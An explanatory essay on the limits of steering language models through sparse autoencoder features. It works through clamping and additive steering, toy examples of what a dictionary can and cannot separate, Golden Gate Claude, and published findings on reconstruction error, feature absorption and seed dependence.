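# The limits of steering neural networks through learned features

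## How models are steered through learned features

Steering a neural network means changing its behaviour while it runs by altering the numbers it computes between input and output. The weights set in training stay the same, and the prompt can too. Most of the research concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots, which write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In feature steering, the possible changes come from a separate network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE learns thousands or millions of directions from the model's internal activity, and many of them correspond to something a person can name, such as a city, a bug in a program, or flattery.

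If every concept had its own direction, we could control a model by finding a concept's direction and strengthening or weakening it. How closely steering matches this in practice depends on what the directions are and how changing them affects the model.

### Activations and directions

The usual kind of language model, a transformer, is a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector per token, called the activation, which is often a few thousand numbers long. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running sum that passes up the stack is called the residual stream, a view of transformers that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The residual stream is a convenient place to intervene because a change made there at one layer is available to every later layer.

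Most researchers in this area work from the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. If one concept is present with strength $s_1$ and another with strength $s_2$, the activation is roughly $s_1 w_1 + s_2 w_2 + \dots$, where each $w$ is a fixed vector for one concept. In the standard example, subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen".

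A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ directions at right angles to one another, and a language model handles far more concepts than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five inputs into two dimensions and then recover them. When the inputs were always active, a network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. As the inputs were zero more often, it kept more than two, and eventually all five, arranged like the points of a pentagon. Representing more concepts than a space has dimensions is called superposition.

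When five concepts are represented by the points of a pentagon, neighbouring concepts are 72 degrees apart, so switching on one at strength 1 also gives a reading of 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on the two far points. A ReLU, the operation that turns negative numbers into zero, removes the −0.81s, and a small negative offset can remove the 0.31s. But if two concepts that are not neighbours are switched on, their sum points at the concept between them, which reads 0.62 while the two that are on read only 0.19. The scheme works only because concepts are rarely on together. With thousands of dimensions the overlaps can be much smaller, but they don't vanish, so a push along one direction still changes the reading on any direction that overlaps with it. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of their toy networks' behaviour carries over to real networks.

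### What a sparse autoencoder learns

If an activation really is a sum of a few directions out of a very large set, one can try to recover the set from examples. An SAE does this by learning to rewrite activations under a penalty for using many directions at once. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of feature strengths $z(x)$, the feature code, and its decoder turns the code back into an approximate activation $\hat{x}$. In the basic form given by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, the two halves are

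$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

and training adjusts all the $W$s and $b$s to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1 .$$

The left-hand term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The right-hand term penalizes the sum of the feature strengths, and $\lambda$ sets the size of that penalty. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, written $d_i$ below for feature $i$, and the whole set of features is the dictionary. The SAE could lower the penalty without using fewer features by shrinking its feature strengths and lengthening its directions to match. To prevent this, some versions hold the directions at a fixed length, while others multiply each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction.

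In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and the reconstructed activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. The remaining variance, up to 35%, is in the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, which no feature describes. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, so it had only about 12 million working features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also point out that no dictionary is guaranteed to be complete.

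### Clamping, adding, and subtracting averages

Clamping means holding a feature at a chosen value whatever the input. Jørgensen and Hansen write out the procedure that Templeton's team introduced:

1. Run the model up to the SAE's layer and take the activation $x$.
2. Encode and decode it, and keep the error $e = x - \hat{x}$.
3. In the feature code, replace the strength of the chosen feature $f$ with a value $\alpha$, leave every other entry alone, and decode the edited code.
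4. Add $e$ back, and let the remaining layers run on the result.

They repeat this at every token. Step 4 is there because the SAE's rewriting is lossy. Without it, the edit would also delete everything the features had failed to capture. Put the steps together and most of the terms cancel:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + (\alpha - z_f(x))\, d_f .$$

So clamping one feature moves the activation only along that feature's direction, by a distance that depends on the input. If $\alpha$ is 10, the activation moves by $8\,d_f$ on a token where the feature's value is 2, by $10\,d_f$ where it is 0, and not at all where it is already 10. The effect on the text is less predictable because the later layers are not linear.

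Implementations differ in how they treat the error term. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) replaces the activation with the decoder's output, so whatever the SAE missed is lost before any steering is applied. It also raises the feature by a multiple of the strongest feature's activation on the prompt, whereas a clamp would fix it at a set value. "Steering with an SAE feature" can thus refer to somewhat different operations, which may matter when two experiments disagree.

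Adding a decoder direction $d_f$ is simpler. One picks a strength $s$ and computes $x_{\text{new}} = x + s\,d_f$ at each chosen token. The SAE need not run, because only its stored direction is used, and the added vector is the same whether or not the concept was already present. The direction can also combine several features. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) averages each feature's strength over texts that show a behaviour, subtracts its average over neutral texts, and builds a direction from the decoder vectors of the features with the largest differences. The hope is that a few selective features will introduce fewer unrelated attributes than a cruder vector would.

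The cruder vector is the difference in means, which needs no SAE:

$$v = \operatorname{mean}(x \mid \text{concept present}) - \operatorname{mean}(x \mid \text{concept absent}).$$

One then adds a multiple of $v$ to the activations. In the best-known method, contrastive activation addition, the examples are triplets of a prompt, an answer that shows the behaviour and an answer that does not (*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, 2026). Averaging cancels random differences between the two sets of answers but keeps systematic ones, including those nobody intended. If the polite answers also happen to be longer, $v$ will partly encode length. Steering can also be unreliable. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which a vector that made sense on some inputs had a weaker effect, no effect or even the opposite effect on others.

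Templeton's team roughly compared steering with features to steering with differences in means. They took seven concepts for which feature steering had worked and built a difference vector for each from the few example texts that would have sufficed to find the feature. The vectors steered about as well as the features for two concepts, gender bias and agreement. For the other five, including secrecy, sycophancy and code errors, only the features gave useful steering. This is some evidence that features are more convenient when examples are scarce, but much weaker evidence that they are the better method, because the team chose the seven concepts from the features' successes, tuned the strengths by hand and judged the outputs by eye. The team expected that with more examples the difference vectors might do as well or better.

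### How features get their labels

Features come out of training without labels, so someone has to work out what each one stands for, usually by running a large body of text through the model and reading the passages on which the feature is strongest. For example, one Claude 3 Sonnet feature fired on a misspelt variable name in a Python program. It fired on similar mistakes in C and Scheme, which ruled out a feature for Python alone, but did not fire on a misspelling in ordinary English, which ruled out typos in general. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. The researchers labelled the feature "errors in code" and then checked the label by steering. When they clamped the feature to three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for a program that had no error.

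Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so language models write most of the labels. In Karvonen and colleagues' procedure, a model is given a range of passages that activate a feature and writes a description of the feature. It is then given a new mixture of activating and random passages and uses only the description to predict which ones activate the feature. The label's score is the accuracy of those predictions. Jørgensen and Hansen use human tags instead of model-written descriptions. They match features to the topics that users assigned to their own posts on Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites.

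Both methods describe what activates a feature, which can be a poor guide to what amplifying it does. Arad and colleagues measured the two separately in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They projected each feature's direction onto the model's vocabulary to get a list of associated words. They then measured how often those words appeared among the tokens that activated the feature, and how much more likely the model was to write them when the feature was amplified. Features rarely scored high on both measures. A feature from layer 8 activated regularly on the word "primary", yet amplifying it never introduced the idea of "primary"; at high strength the text collapsed into repetitions of "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature from layer 22 scored zero on the first measure, but amplifying it by the right amount produced readable sentences about a girl's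 hair. Features in the first half of the model mostly resembled the "primary" one, while those in the last third mostly resembled the "hair" one.

A label is a hypothesis about a feature, and steering is one way to test it. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) selects features by statistics of when they fire rather than by their labels, on the grounds that interpreting every feature is unrealistic and that the interpretable ones are not necessarily the useful ones.

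### Golden Gate Claude

*Scaling Monosemanticity*, published in May 2024, made feature steering widely known. One feature in its largest SAE responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in photographs and in English, Japanese, Russian, Greek and other languages, although the SAE had been trained only on text. The feature also responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues clamped it to ten times its highest value on the SAE's training data.

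Claude would normally answer a question about its physical form by saying that it was an AI model and had none. Anthropic reported that with the clamp on, it replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its form as "the iconic bridge itself". The company then put a steered version online for 24 hours. According to its announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would suggest that a user with ten dollars to spend drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and would answer a request for a love story with one about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. When Willison (2024) asked the steered model to name a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

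This is strong evidence that the feature has a causal role, because its label came from the texts that activate it, while the effect appeared in conversations unrelated to bridges. Anthropic called the intervention "a precise, surgical change", which seems accurate about the concept that was changed but too generous otherwise. The model mentioned the bridge in answer to almost any question, relevant or not, because the clamping formula applies the same $\alpha$ at every token and doesn't specify when the bridge is worth mentioning. The strength was also far outside the normal range. Templeton's team found that they usually had to go beyond a feature's observed values to get interesting results, perhaps because related features normally activate together and they were changing only one. Extreme values reduced the output to nonsense.

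Feature steering has to compete with other ways to get a model to talk about bridges. Prompting puts the request in the text, for instance as an opening instruction to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the desired behaviour, sometimes by training only a small set of added weights, as in LoRA. Supervised steering vectors, the simplest of which is the difference in means, use labelled examples to find a direction for one concept chosen in advance.

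### Three versions of the question

Steering a model toward a single topic in all its output is easy. It is harder to target a distinction, such as one bridge but not another, or a city's country but not its continent. A model encodes a distinction at a given layer if inputs on either side of it produce systematically different activations there. A dictionary encodes the distinction if the feature codes differ as well. This doesn't require a dedicated feature, because several features can encode a distinction jointly. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together pick out New York City. Dictionary size also matters, since a single San Francisco feature in the smallest of the Claude dictionaries corresponds to eleven narrower ones in the largest.

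Suppose someone wants a model to talk more about the Golden Gate Bridge without talking more about the nearby Bay Bridge. There are three situations to distinguish.

The model and the dictionary may both distinguish the two bridges, with features that respond to one and not the other. Editing those features may still change the text in unintended ways, because feature directions overlap, the labels may be wrong, and someone has to choose how strong the edit should be.

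Alternatively, the model may encode the difference between the two bridges when the dictionary does not. Their activations differ, but both produce the same feature code, perhaps through a general feature for bridges in the area. The difference is then in the reconstruction error. No choice of feature values can single out one bridge, but a clamp that adds the error back still passes the difference on to the later layers. The important questions are whether those layers can use it to respond differently to the same steering change, and whether a supervised vector could have targeted it directly.

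If the model never learned to tell the two bridges apart, its activations are the same for both, and even a better dictionary could not separate them. It is unclear whether any edit at that layer could introduce the distinction, or whether that would take further training or a prompt that explains the difference.

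## A worked example of what a feature edit can and cannot separate

A toy model with three-dimensional activations can show what happens when a model encodes a difference that its dictionary lacks. The dictionary has two features, "dog" with direction $d_1 = (1,0,0)$ and "small" with direction $d_2 = (0,1,0)$. The encoder reads the first two coordinates. The model also uses the third coordinate, with direction $(0,0,1)$, to tell terriers from poodles, but no feature covers it.

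A terrier gives the activation $(2,1,1)$ and a poodle gives $(2,1,-1)$. Both have the feature code $(2,1)$, which decodes to $(2,1,0)$. The two activations differ only in their reconstruction error, which is $(0,0,1)$ for the terrier and $(0,0,-1)$ for the poodle.

### Inputs that share a code

Suppose we clamp "dog" to 5 and add the error back. The terrier moves to $(5,1,1)$ and the poodle to $(5,1,-1)$. The difference between them is still $(0,0,2)$, as it was before the edit. Clamping "small" instead, or both features at once, also leaves this difference unchanged.

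This holds for any edit computed from the feature code. Let $g$ be a rule, however complicated, that takes a code and returns a new one. The edited activation is $x_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{dec}(g(z(x))) + e(x)$, where dec is the decoder. If two inputs $x$ and $y$ have the same code, their decoded parts are equal after the edit, and they were equal before it too. So

$$x_{\text{new}} - y_{\text{new}} = e(x) - e(y) = x - y .$$

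It matters that the edit keeps the error, but not how many dimensions there are or how good the SAE is. An edit that discards the error, like the one Arad and colleagues used, would send both dogs to the same point, $(5,1,0)$.

Jørgensen and Hansen treat an SAE as a set of unlabelled linear probes (simple detectors). Two inputs share a code when every probe gives the same value for both. Real inputs will seldom match exactly, but small differences in their codes don't help much in separating them. Clamping feature $f$ changes the difference between two activations by $-(z_f(x) - z_f(y))\,d_f$, so if the two inputs have nearly the same value on that feature, the clamp barely changes their difference.

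### Reaching the missing direction

With labelled examples of the two breeds, we don't need the dictionary. Subtracting the terrier's activation from the poodle's gives the supervised vector $(0,0,-2)$, and adding it to the terrier gives $(2,1,-1)$, which is the poodle. Adding it to the poodle gives $(2,1,-3)$, which matches neither breed. The vector changes activations along the direction that the features missed, but it does so for both breeds. To convert terriers and leave poodles alone, we would also need a rule for when to add it, such as "only if the third coordinate is positive", which is possible because the model encodes the difference between the breeds.

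The dictionary may also reach the missing direction by accident. Add a third feature, $d_3 = (1,1,1)/\sqrt{3}$, that stays at zero unless its reading exceeds 3. The terrier's reading is $4/\sqrt{3} \approx 2.31$ and the poodle's is $2/\sqrt{3} \approx 1.15$, so the feature is silent on both and they still share a code. Yet

$$\sqrt{3}\,d_3 - d_1 - d_2 = (0,0,1),$$

and subtracting twice this combination turns the terrier into the poodle.

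Real dictionaries are usually overcomplete, meaning they have more directions than the activation has dimensions. If those directions span the whole space, every steering vector is some combination of them, so even a dictionary without a terrier feature can produce the terrier direction. But we can't work out which combination to use from the code or the labels. We could calculate the coefficients $\sqrt{3}$, $-1$ and $-1$ only if we already knew the terrier direction, and then we could just add it. The combination also gives $d_3$ a negative strength, which an encoder with a ReLU never outputs.

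Mixed features like $d_3$ are plausible. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that training an SAE to reconstruct activations cannot reliably separate features that always occur together. How often real dictionaries miss something the model represents is an empirical question.

### A distinction nobody chose

The shared-code argument is about activations at the edited layer. The edit leaves the difference between the terrier and the poodle unchanged there, but later layers can respond to that difference in a new way. Suppose one later unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - 3 - h_3)$, where $h_1$ and $h_3$ are the first and third coordinates. Before the edit, it outputs 0 for both dogs, since the sum inside is $-2$ for the terrier and 0 for the poodle. After we clamp "dog" to 5, it outputs 1 for the terrier and 3 for the poodle, so the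 edit has made the unit's output depend on breed.

An edit can also hide a difference. A unit computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_3 - 2)$ outputs 1 on the terrier and 0 on the poodle, but with "dog" clamped to 0 it outputs 0 on both.

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) constructed a similar case for the difference in means. Their small network assigns an input to class A if any of three ReLU units fires, and one of those units never fires on an unedited input. They added the mean difference between the classes to two class-B inputs. Both switched to class A, but one did so only because that third unit fired. When they moved that edited activation to the nearest mixture of natural class-A activations, the unit stopped firing and the network no longer assigned the input to class A.

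In an extended version of the network, the side effect depends on a separate context value. The edited input stays in class A when that value is below 0.75 and moves to class C when it is above 0.75. Without the edit, the input could not move to class C at any context value below 1. Someone who tested the edit only at low context values would conclude that it was safe.

These toy networks show only that such effects are possible. In real models, Grant and colleagues found that edited activations often lie outside the natural distribution, whether they came from mean differences, SAE reconstructions, or distributed alignment search (DAS), a supervised method that finds the subspace carrying a chosen variable by swapping it between inputs. They don't think this invalidates the methods. Some departures are harmless because later weights cancel them, just as the breed coordinate would be irrelevant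 if no later unit depended on it.

### When the model does not compute the distinction

Now suppose that the model has no breed coordinate and gives $(2,1,0)$ for both dogs, and that everything else it has computed up to that layer is also the same. Adding a fixed vector then produces the same activation for both dogs, so every later layer gets the same input and the output is the same. This is true of any edit computed from the activations alone.

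The activations for "terrier" and "poodle" would not be exactly equal in practice, because the words are different inputs. A more realistic model has different activations for them but no later computation that turns the difference into knowledge about breeds. Adding a fixed vector to both activations doesn't change the difference between them. It might push some later unit over a threshold, as in the ReLU example, but there is no reason for the result to have anything to do with terriers.

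An outside detector can supply the missing information. For example, a separate program could look for terrier breeds in the user's text and switch the steering on only when it finds one. The edit becomes $x + c\,v$, where $c$ is 1 for terriers and 0 otherwise. The two outputs can now differ even if the original activations were identical, provided the model responds to $v$. Conditional steering, which developers use to make models refuse only harmful requests, for example, relies on a similar switch.

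### Steered activations and natural ones

In the dog example, steering with the supervised vector produces exactly the same activation as an ordinary input. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that this almost never happens in a real network. "Non-surjective" here means that some steered activations correspond to no prompt.

A model with a limited context window accepts a finite number of prompts, so its natural activations are a finite set of points in a continuous space. Shifting one of those points by a vector is very unlikely to move it exactly onto another. The proof treats the squared distance between the steered activation of one prompt and the natural activation of another as a function of the model's weights. If the network's operations are real-analytic, meaning that they equal their Taylor series near every point, this function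 is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. Constructing one choice of weights for which the distance isn't zero rules out the first case and completes the proof.

The result covers random vectors, differences in means, and even vectors chosen to match another prompt's activation, such as $(0,0,-2)$ in the dog example. A vector chosen this way produces the match at one token, but the match almost surely fails at the next.

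The proof assumes smooth activation functions such as GELU (not plain ReLU), randomly initialized weights and a finite amount of training. For differences in means, it also assumes at least two prompts on each side, some variation in length, and no position at which all the prompts on one side share a token. Mishra and colleagues consider this true of all practical data, but prompts for chat models usually open with the same template tokens. I think this leaves a gap in the proof but is unlikely to produce exact matches.

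The theorem concerns exact equality, so it would apply equally to a shift of one part in a billion and doesn't measure how strange a steered activation is. In accompanying experiments on three small models, Mishra and colleagues tried to recover prompts from activations by testing every token in the vocabulary at each position. This worked on natural activations but failed at the first token on steered ones, which were far from anything a single token could produce. When the researchers took the nearest token at each position anyway, they mostly recovered the original prompt. The steered activations looked like displaced versions of the original prompt's activations, with no sign that they had moved towards those of a different prompt.

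Steering can still reproduce part of what a prompt does. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) studied a single attention head, the component that lets one token draw on others by taking a weighted average of their contributions. Adding a token to the prompt adds a term to that average. They proved that shifting the activation of one existing token can give exactly the same average, because the shifted token can play the combined role of both. This requires a direction that changes how much attention the token attracts without changing what it contributes.

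The match is consistent with the non-surjectivity proof because different activations can produce the same head output. It covers only one layer and assumes the rest of the context stays fixed. The possible error grows in proportion to the distance between the attending token's activation and the set of activations for which the match is exact. Zhu and Zhu do not show that steering can reproduce a prompt's effect on a whole model.

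### Steering and weight updates

Small weight changes from fine-tuning have much the same effect as steering. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared the two for the feed-forward part of a transformer layer. To a first approximation, changing its weights affects the output in the same form as changing its input, but adds one term from the final weight matrix. Steering after the feed-forward part can supply that term.

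For larger changes, fine-tuning and steering can express different functions. A simplified layer outputs $x + F(x)$, where $x$ is the input carried forward and $F(x)$ is what the layer computes from it. Let $x$ be a single number and $F(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. Fine-tuning the weights after $F$ gives $x + \alpha F(x)$, which changes only the second term. Steering of the kind that Adila and colleagues study multiplies the whole output, giving $\beta(x + F(x))$. Neither method alone can produce the absolute value of $x$, which is $-x + 2F(x)$, but combining them can.

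Their steering is more flexible than a fixed vector because it depends on the input. Adding a fixed vector $c$ gives $x + F(x) + c$, so the outputs for $x = -1$ and $x = 1$ are $-1 + c$ and $2 + c$. These are always 3 apart, for the same reason that the two dogs stay $(0,0,2)$ apart.

Later layers of a deep network can respond nonlinearly to a constant shift, which makes this limitation less severe. Adila and colleagues trained one fixed vector per layer on six reasoning and question-answering benchmarks. Averaged over the benchmarks, the vectors came within 1.7 to 4.7 percentage points of full fine-tuning, depending on the model. The largest gap for Qwen 3 4B was on ListOps, a test of nested list operations, where fixed vectors fell 11.8 points short of full fine-tuning and input-dependent steering fell 3.1 points short. These vectors were trained on the task itself, so the results show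 what fixed additions can do when optimized directly, not that a dictionary would supply equally good ones.

### What the model computes from

If clamping a "dog" feature makes a model write about dogs, the model may be reasoning from an altered idea of the subject, or the edit may just be making dog-related words more likely. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) designed experiments to distinguish these two possibilities.

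The example uses Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, fine-tuned to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. At the token where the model had written the current bit, the edit changed the activation to represent the opposite bit and left the text as it was. The edit used the difference between the average activations for the two bit values, restricted to 16 dimensions. If the model computes from the edited value, it should apply the next move to the new state.

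It did so on 80% of test items under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. When the experimenters changed the next move, the answer changed to match, so the edit had not simply inserted an answer. A second model, Mistral-7B, reached 93% and 94%. Models trained only on final answers stayed at chance, although the bit was just as readable from their activations. A value can therefore be readable from an activation without later layers using it.

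Shih and colleagues then tested Function Vectors, a common kind of steering vector made by averaging the outputs of influential attention heads. The tasks were changing verbs from present to past tense in Qwen and translating English into Spanish in Llama. They started from prompts with scrambled examples and compared steering with copying in activations from prompts with correct examples. They used the effect of copying at every remaining layer as the reference.

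| Edit at the final prompt token | Qwen, present to past | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---:|---:|
| Copy correct-prompt activations at all remaining layers | 100% | 100% |
| Copy the correct-prompt activation at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the Function Vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |
| Add it at the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |

At their usual strength, the vectors were 77 times as large as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. They worked, but evidently not by recreating the activation that a correct prompt produces at that layer. Size alone doesn't explain the effect either. In Llama, equally large vectors in other directions had little effect or an effect in the wrong direction. In Qwen, a vector for a different task produced 67% of the reference effect, at least as much as the right vector, while a random direction produced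 18%.

None of these edits used SAE features, and the Function Vector results come from one task and one layer per model, which Shih and colleagues chose because steering worked there. The one-layer copy may also have failed because the model represents the task at other tokens or builds it up over several layers. The bit-flipping experiment is the stronger result because the rules of the task determine what should happen after each edit. A feature like "dog" has no such rules, so it is much harder to tell whether a clamp has changed what the model is reasoning about or only what it tends to write.

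## Concepts the model knows and the dictionary lacks

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. Templeton and colleagues searched the largest of their three dictionaries and found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. For each borough, they ran a prompt that mentioned it and took the five most active features on the last token. Claude wrote descriptions of those features, and a person judged whether any description was specifically about the borough. This search would have missed a borough feature that ranked sixth or lower, or that had a poor description, so the true share may be higher.

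Broader features may still encode the other boroughs jointly, but someone who wants the model to talk about one of these boroughs has no single feature to clamp. They would have to find the right combination of features, or collect texts about the borough and compute a difference in means.

### Rare concepts

Whether a concept gets a feature depends heavily on how often it occurs. Templeton's team checked 100 to 200 one-word concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Common concepts nearly always had a feature and rare ones mostly did not, though larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts. A concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. For the largest dictionary, which had 12 million working features, that is a little under one occurrence per 12 million tokens.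 By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features to have an even chance.

This rule of thumb comes from three dictionaries for one model. It is still a problem for steering, because features are most convenient when example texts are scarce, and concepts with few example texts are less likely to have a feature.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, introduced SAE stitching, a way to measure what a small dictionary lacks. They add one feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the feature carries information that was missing, and they call it a novel latent ("latent" is another word for feature). If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and they call the feature a reconstruction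 latent. It has to replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary, because adding it alongside them would represent the same information twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they classified the features by similarity. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, a feature counted as novel if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

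One study compared a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 features with one of 768. Of the larger dictionary's features, 657 had no close match in the smaller one. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure". On texts where it was active, the smaller dictionary's squared error was 3.29, against 2.70 elsewhere. The larger dictionary's error also rose on those texts, but only half as much. The pattern was similar on average across all 657 features. So at least part of what a small dictionary lacks is nameable concepts, and their absence adds to its reconstruction error on inputs where they occur.

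### Features made of other features

Some of the reconstruction latents resembled several features of the smaller dictionary. The sparsity penalty might explain this. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one per colour and one per shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one per combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine, although they contain no new information. Someone who wants to make things blue now has to raise three features, each of which also adds a shape.

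Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the feature directions of another SAE. Theirs represented the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary using 2,304 meta-features, about four for each direction. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-features for science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. As a check, they gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's meta-features and asked it to pick the feature from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

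If the breakdown is accurate, steering with the Einstein feature partly steers the model towards Germany and electricity. The breakdown is far from complete, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. But it gives one reason why an accurately labelled feature can have off-target effects. Steering adds every part of the combination wherever it is applied, while the label describes only when the whole combination is active.

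### Features with holes in them

The reverse problem is feature splitting, in which one general feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrow ones in a larger dictionary. A feature for mathematics may split into features for algebra and geometry. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with one feature for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a lowercase l. This does little harm if one knows about both features, but someone who finds and suppresses only the first will leave half of the concept in place.

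A general feature can also remain in the dictionary but miss some cases, which is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues studied the task of naming a word's first letter, which always has a clear right answer. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the model's activations and looked for the SAE feature most closely aligned with the probe. In one dictionary, the feature for S had an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of S-words that the feature detects with the share of its detections that are correct.) But the feature did not activate on "short", even though the model could spell the word and the probe could classify it.

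A feature for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction contained only about a fifth as much of the probe's S direction as the main feature's did, but it was about five times as strong on that token, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing it affected the model's ability to name the letter far more than removing any other feature did. When the researchers first took the S component out of its direction, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect. The "short" feature had absorbed the main one, which the researchers called feature absorption.

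The cause is again the sparsity penalty. Suppose the activation for "short" is $s + w$, where $s$ represents starting with S, $w$ represents the word itself, and both are unit vectors at right angles. A dictionary with a separate feature for each vector needs both features at strength 1, so the penalty on total strength is 2. A dictionary with a feature in the direction $(s + w)/\sqrt{2}$ needs only that feature, at strength $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is about 1.41. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training favours the one with the lower penalty, in which the S feature is off for "short".

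Suppose someone tries to suppress the first letter by clamping the S feature to 0. On "short" the feature is already at 0, so the clamp leaves the S component in place. Clamping the "short" feature to 0 would remove the S component, but it would also remove the model's representation of the word. Anyone can list the exceptions for first letters, but for a feature like deception or bias, nobody knows in advance which cases a narrower feature has absorbed. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, several hundred in all, and changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary did not eliminate it.

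Benchmarks can make these features look better than they are. *Tree SAE* (2026), which follows the same first-letter procedure, treats a feature as representing a letter if its F1 is above 0.4. A feature that is active only on words starting with that letter would pass even if it missed almost three quarters of them.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that splitting and absorption follow from the training objective, regardless of the network. In an ideal dictionary, no feature is active only when another one is. All Labradors are dogs, so a "Labrador" feature and a complete "dog" feature cannot coexist unless they point in the same direction. Training can produce a separate feature for each breed, or a "dog" feature that is off for Labradors. Either way, the lack of a clean "dog" feature is not evidence that the model lacks the general concept. Dorrell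 derived the rule for idealized dictionaries, but none of the 14 million feature pairs in an ordinary GPT-2 SAE broke it on the kind of text used in training.

### What the reconstruction error contains

"Make sure" is one example of a concept in the error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error as a whole, using dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear function to predict the error vector from the activation. The function predicted about half of the error, though the figure ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the dictionary. This should not have worked if the error were just noise. Engels and colleagues infer that there are large linear subspaces that the SAE mostly fails to learn.

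The size of the error was even more predictable than its direction. Larger dictionaries also had large errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so the errors are not randomly distributed.

The part of the error that no linear function predicts probably contains fewer of the concepts that a larger dictionary would eventually learn. In the middle layers, its size stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features per token was held fixed. New SAEs trained on this part also reconstructed their input less accurately and had less interpretable features than SAEs trained on the predictable part.

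Supervised vectors can reach directions in the predictable part of the error, as the terrier example showed, but someone has to know which distinction to look for. It is less clear what steering could do with the rest, since every method here works by adding directions. When the researchers replaced activations with SAE reconstructions, losing either part of the error made next-token predictions worse in proportion to that part's size. A clamp that discards the error will therefore make predictions somewhat worse, apart from any effect of the steering itself.

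Dorrell's theory also implies that a concept can stay in the error if it varies freely while the learned features are off, but that a narrower version of a learned concept cannot do so as easily. If the dictionary has a "dog" feature and none for Labradors, training tilts the "dog" direction towards Labradors, even when the model keeps the two concepts at right angles. Adding the "dog" feature then also adds a small amount of the Labrador concept.

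### The same data with a different seed

Which features a dictionary contains depends on the random weights from which SAE training starts, as well as on the model and the dictionary size. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same data in the same order but different random seeds. They paired each feature with a counterpart in the other dictionary, making the pairs as similar as possible overall, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its counterpart's. Only 42% of the features were shared. For a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

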